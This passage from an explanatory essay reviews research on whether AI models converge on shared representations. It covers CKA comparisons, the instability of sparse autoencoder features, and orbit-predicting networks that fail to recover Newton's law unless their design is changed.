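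The design of the networks may also make them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and includes untrained networks with random weights. The untrained networks scored 0.864 on CKA and the trained ones 0.612. The paper attributes the agreement that remains after training to similar designs and to the statistics of human language. However, Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is easily inflated, so the untrained networks' high score may be partly due to a flaw in the measure. The statistics of language also depend partly on the world people write about.

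*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models of molecules, materials and proteins also become more alike as they improve, even with different inputs, designs and training tasks. This is stronger evidence for structure in the world than agreement about photographs is, because the arrangement of atoms doesn't depend on human categories. But scientists chose which molecules and materials to include and how to describe them, so the models still share some human choices.

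Comparing models that differ only in their training data would help show why models agree. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes three copies of one vision model, each trained on 10 million images. One copy learned from everyday human scenes, one from microscope images of cells and one from satellite photographs. If these copies agreed about pictures that none of them had seen, everyday photographs could not explain the agreement, but their shared design or training task still might.

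Even if models converge, the categories they share may not be human ones. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two models could arrive at the same distinction even if people had no adequate way to describe it. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that such mismatches will be rare for the concepts people rely on most, but researchers can't confirm this without comparing the models with people as well as with each other.

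### Concepts that change with the tool

Comparing embeddings shows which things a model places close together, but not which concepts it uses to place them. To find those concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's internal activity from a list of units. It can use only a few units for each input, so researchers hope each unit will stand for a single concept, such as "Germany". The researcher decides how many units the list contains.

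In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find one correct list of concepts. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 units, on the small language model GPT-2, and also compared two for Google's Gemma 2. They then moved units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller one became better at rebuilding the model's activity, the new unit had added information it lacked. If it became worse, the unit had repeated information it already had.

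The smaller lists of units were incomplete. The larger lists filled some of the gaps, but they also contained units that combined several simpler ones. When the researchers trained another autoencoder to break down the units of a large one, it split a unit for "Einstein" into simpler units, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Larger autoencoders combine concepts into single units because training penalises the use of many units at once. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six units can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two units, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. An autoencoder with nine units can have one for every combination, so it needs only "blue square". The larger autoencoder therefore incurs a smaller penalty, even though its units contain no new information.

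One sparse autoencoder might have a unit for dolphins while another represents them with units for "mammal" and "lives in the sea", and both could reconstruct the model's activity equally well. Chan, Lang and Jenner give a theoretical example of this problem, a rotating gear whose speed and temperature carry the same information as its speed and the sum of the two. Leask and colleagues call the choice of autoencoder size subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Researchers' purposes therefore affect which concepts they find, but this doesn't show where the model's own categories came from. The model may have no single set of concepts, or it may have one that sparse autoencoders can't find.

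Autoencoders of the same size can still produce different units, because training starts from random numbers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a unit reappeared when training started from different numbers. The units that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and predict text. The others mattered less individually, and many responded to rare surface features of the text. They were not just noise, though, because groups of them covered the same small region of the model's space each time, and only the way the autoencoder divided that region changed.

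*PhysSAE* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks that solve equations from physics. It pairs the most similar units from different runs and reports an average similarity of about 0.35, where 1 would mean that the paired units pointed in the same direction. These networks learn from equations rather than human writing, so vague words can't explain the ambiguity.

### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

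Newton explained planetary orbits with a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits would learn to use these quantities. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits.

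The researchers then gave the model some examples of the forces on planets and trained it to predict the rest. If it had organised orbits by mass, distance and velocity, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

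The data contained no human descriptions of planets, so human categories can't explain the model's failure. The result is evidence against the idea that good predictions are enough to make a model find the simplest structure behind them. But it doesn't show that the model's categories were bad for its original task. A network can continue an orbit without calculating a force, just as Kepler described the orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them.

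The same researchers found a clearer effect of training purpose in models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two boards can have different pieces on them and still allow the same next moves. When the researchers taught the models new tasks, the models tended to treat such boards alike. When they asked one model to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. Grouping these boards together works for predicting the next legal move, but not for finding out which player has more pieces.

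These experiments can't separate the effect of the task from that of the network's design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the design of the orbit predictor and got a different result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that this network had learned only a rough map of space, which made it hard to calculate distances. They gave their own network continuous coordinates and added small errors to its training positions so that its prediction errors wouldn't build up.

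Liu and colleagues also varied how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, it represented the force internally, as in Newton's theory. Both networks learned to predict the same kind of orbit, so neither the world nor the training task explains the difference. Liu and colleagues could choose a design that led to Newton's force because they already knew what they wanted the network to find.
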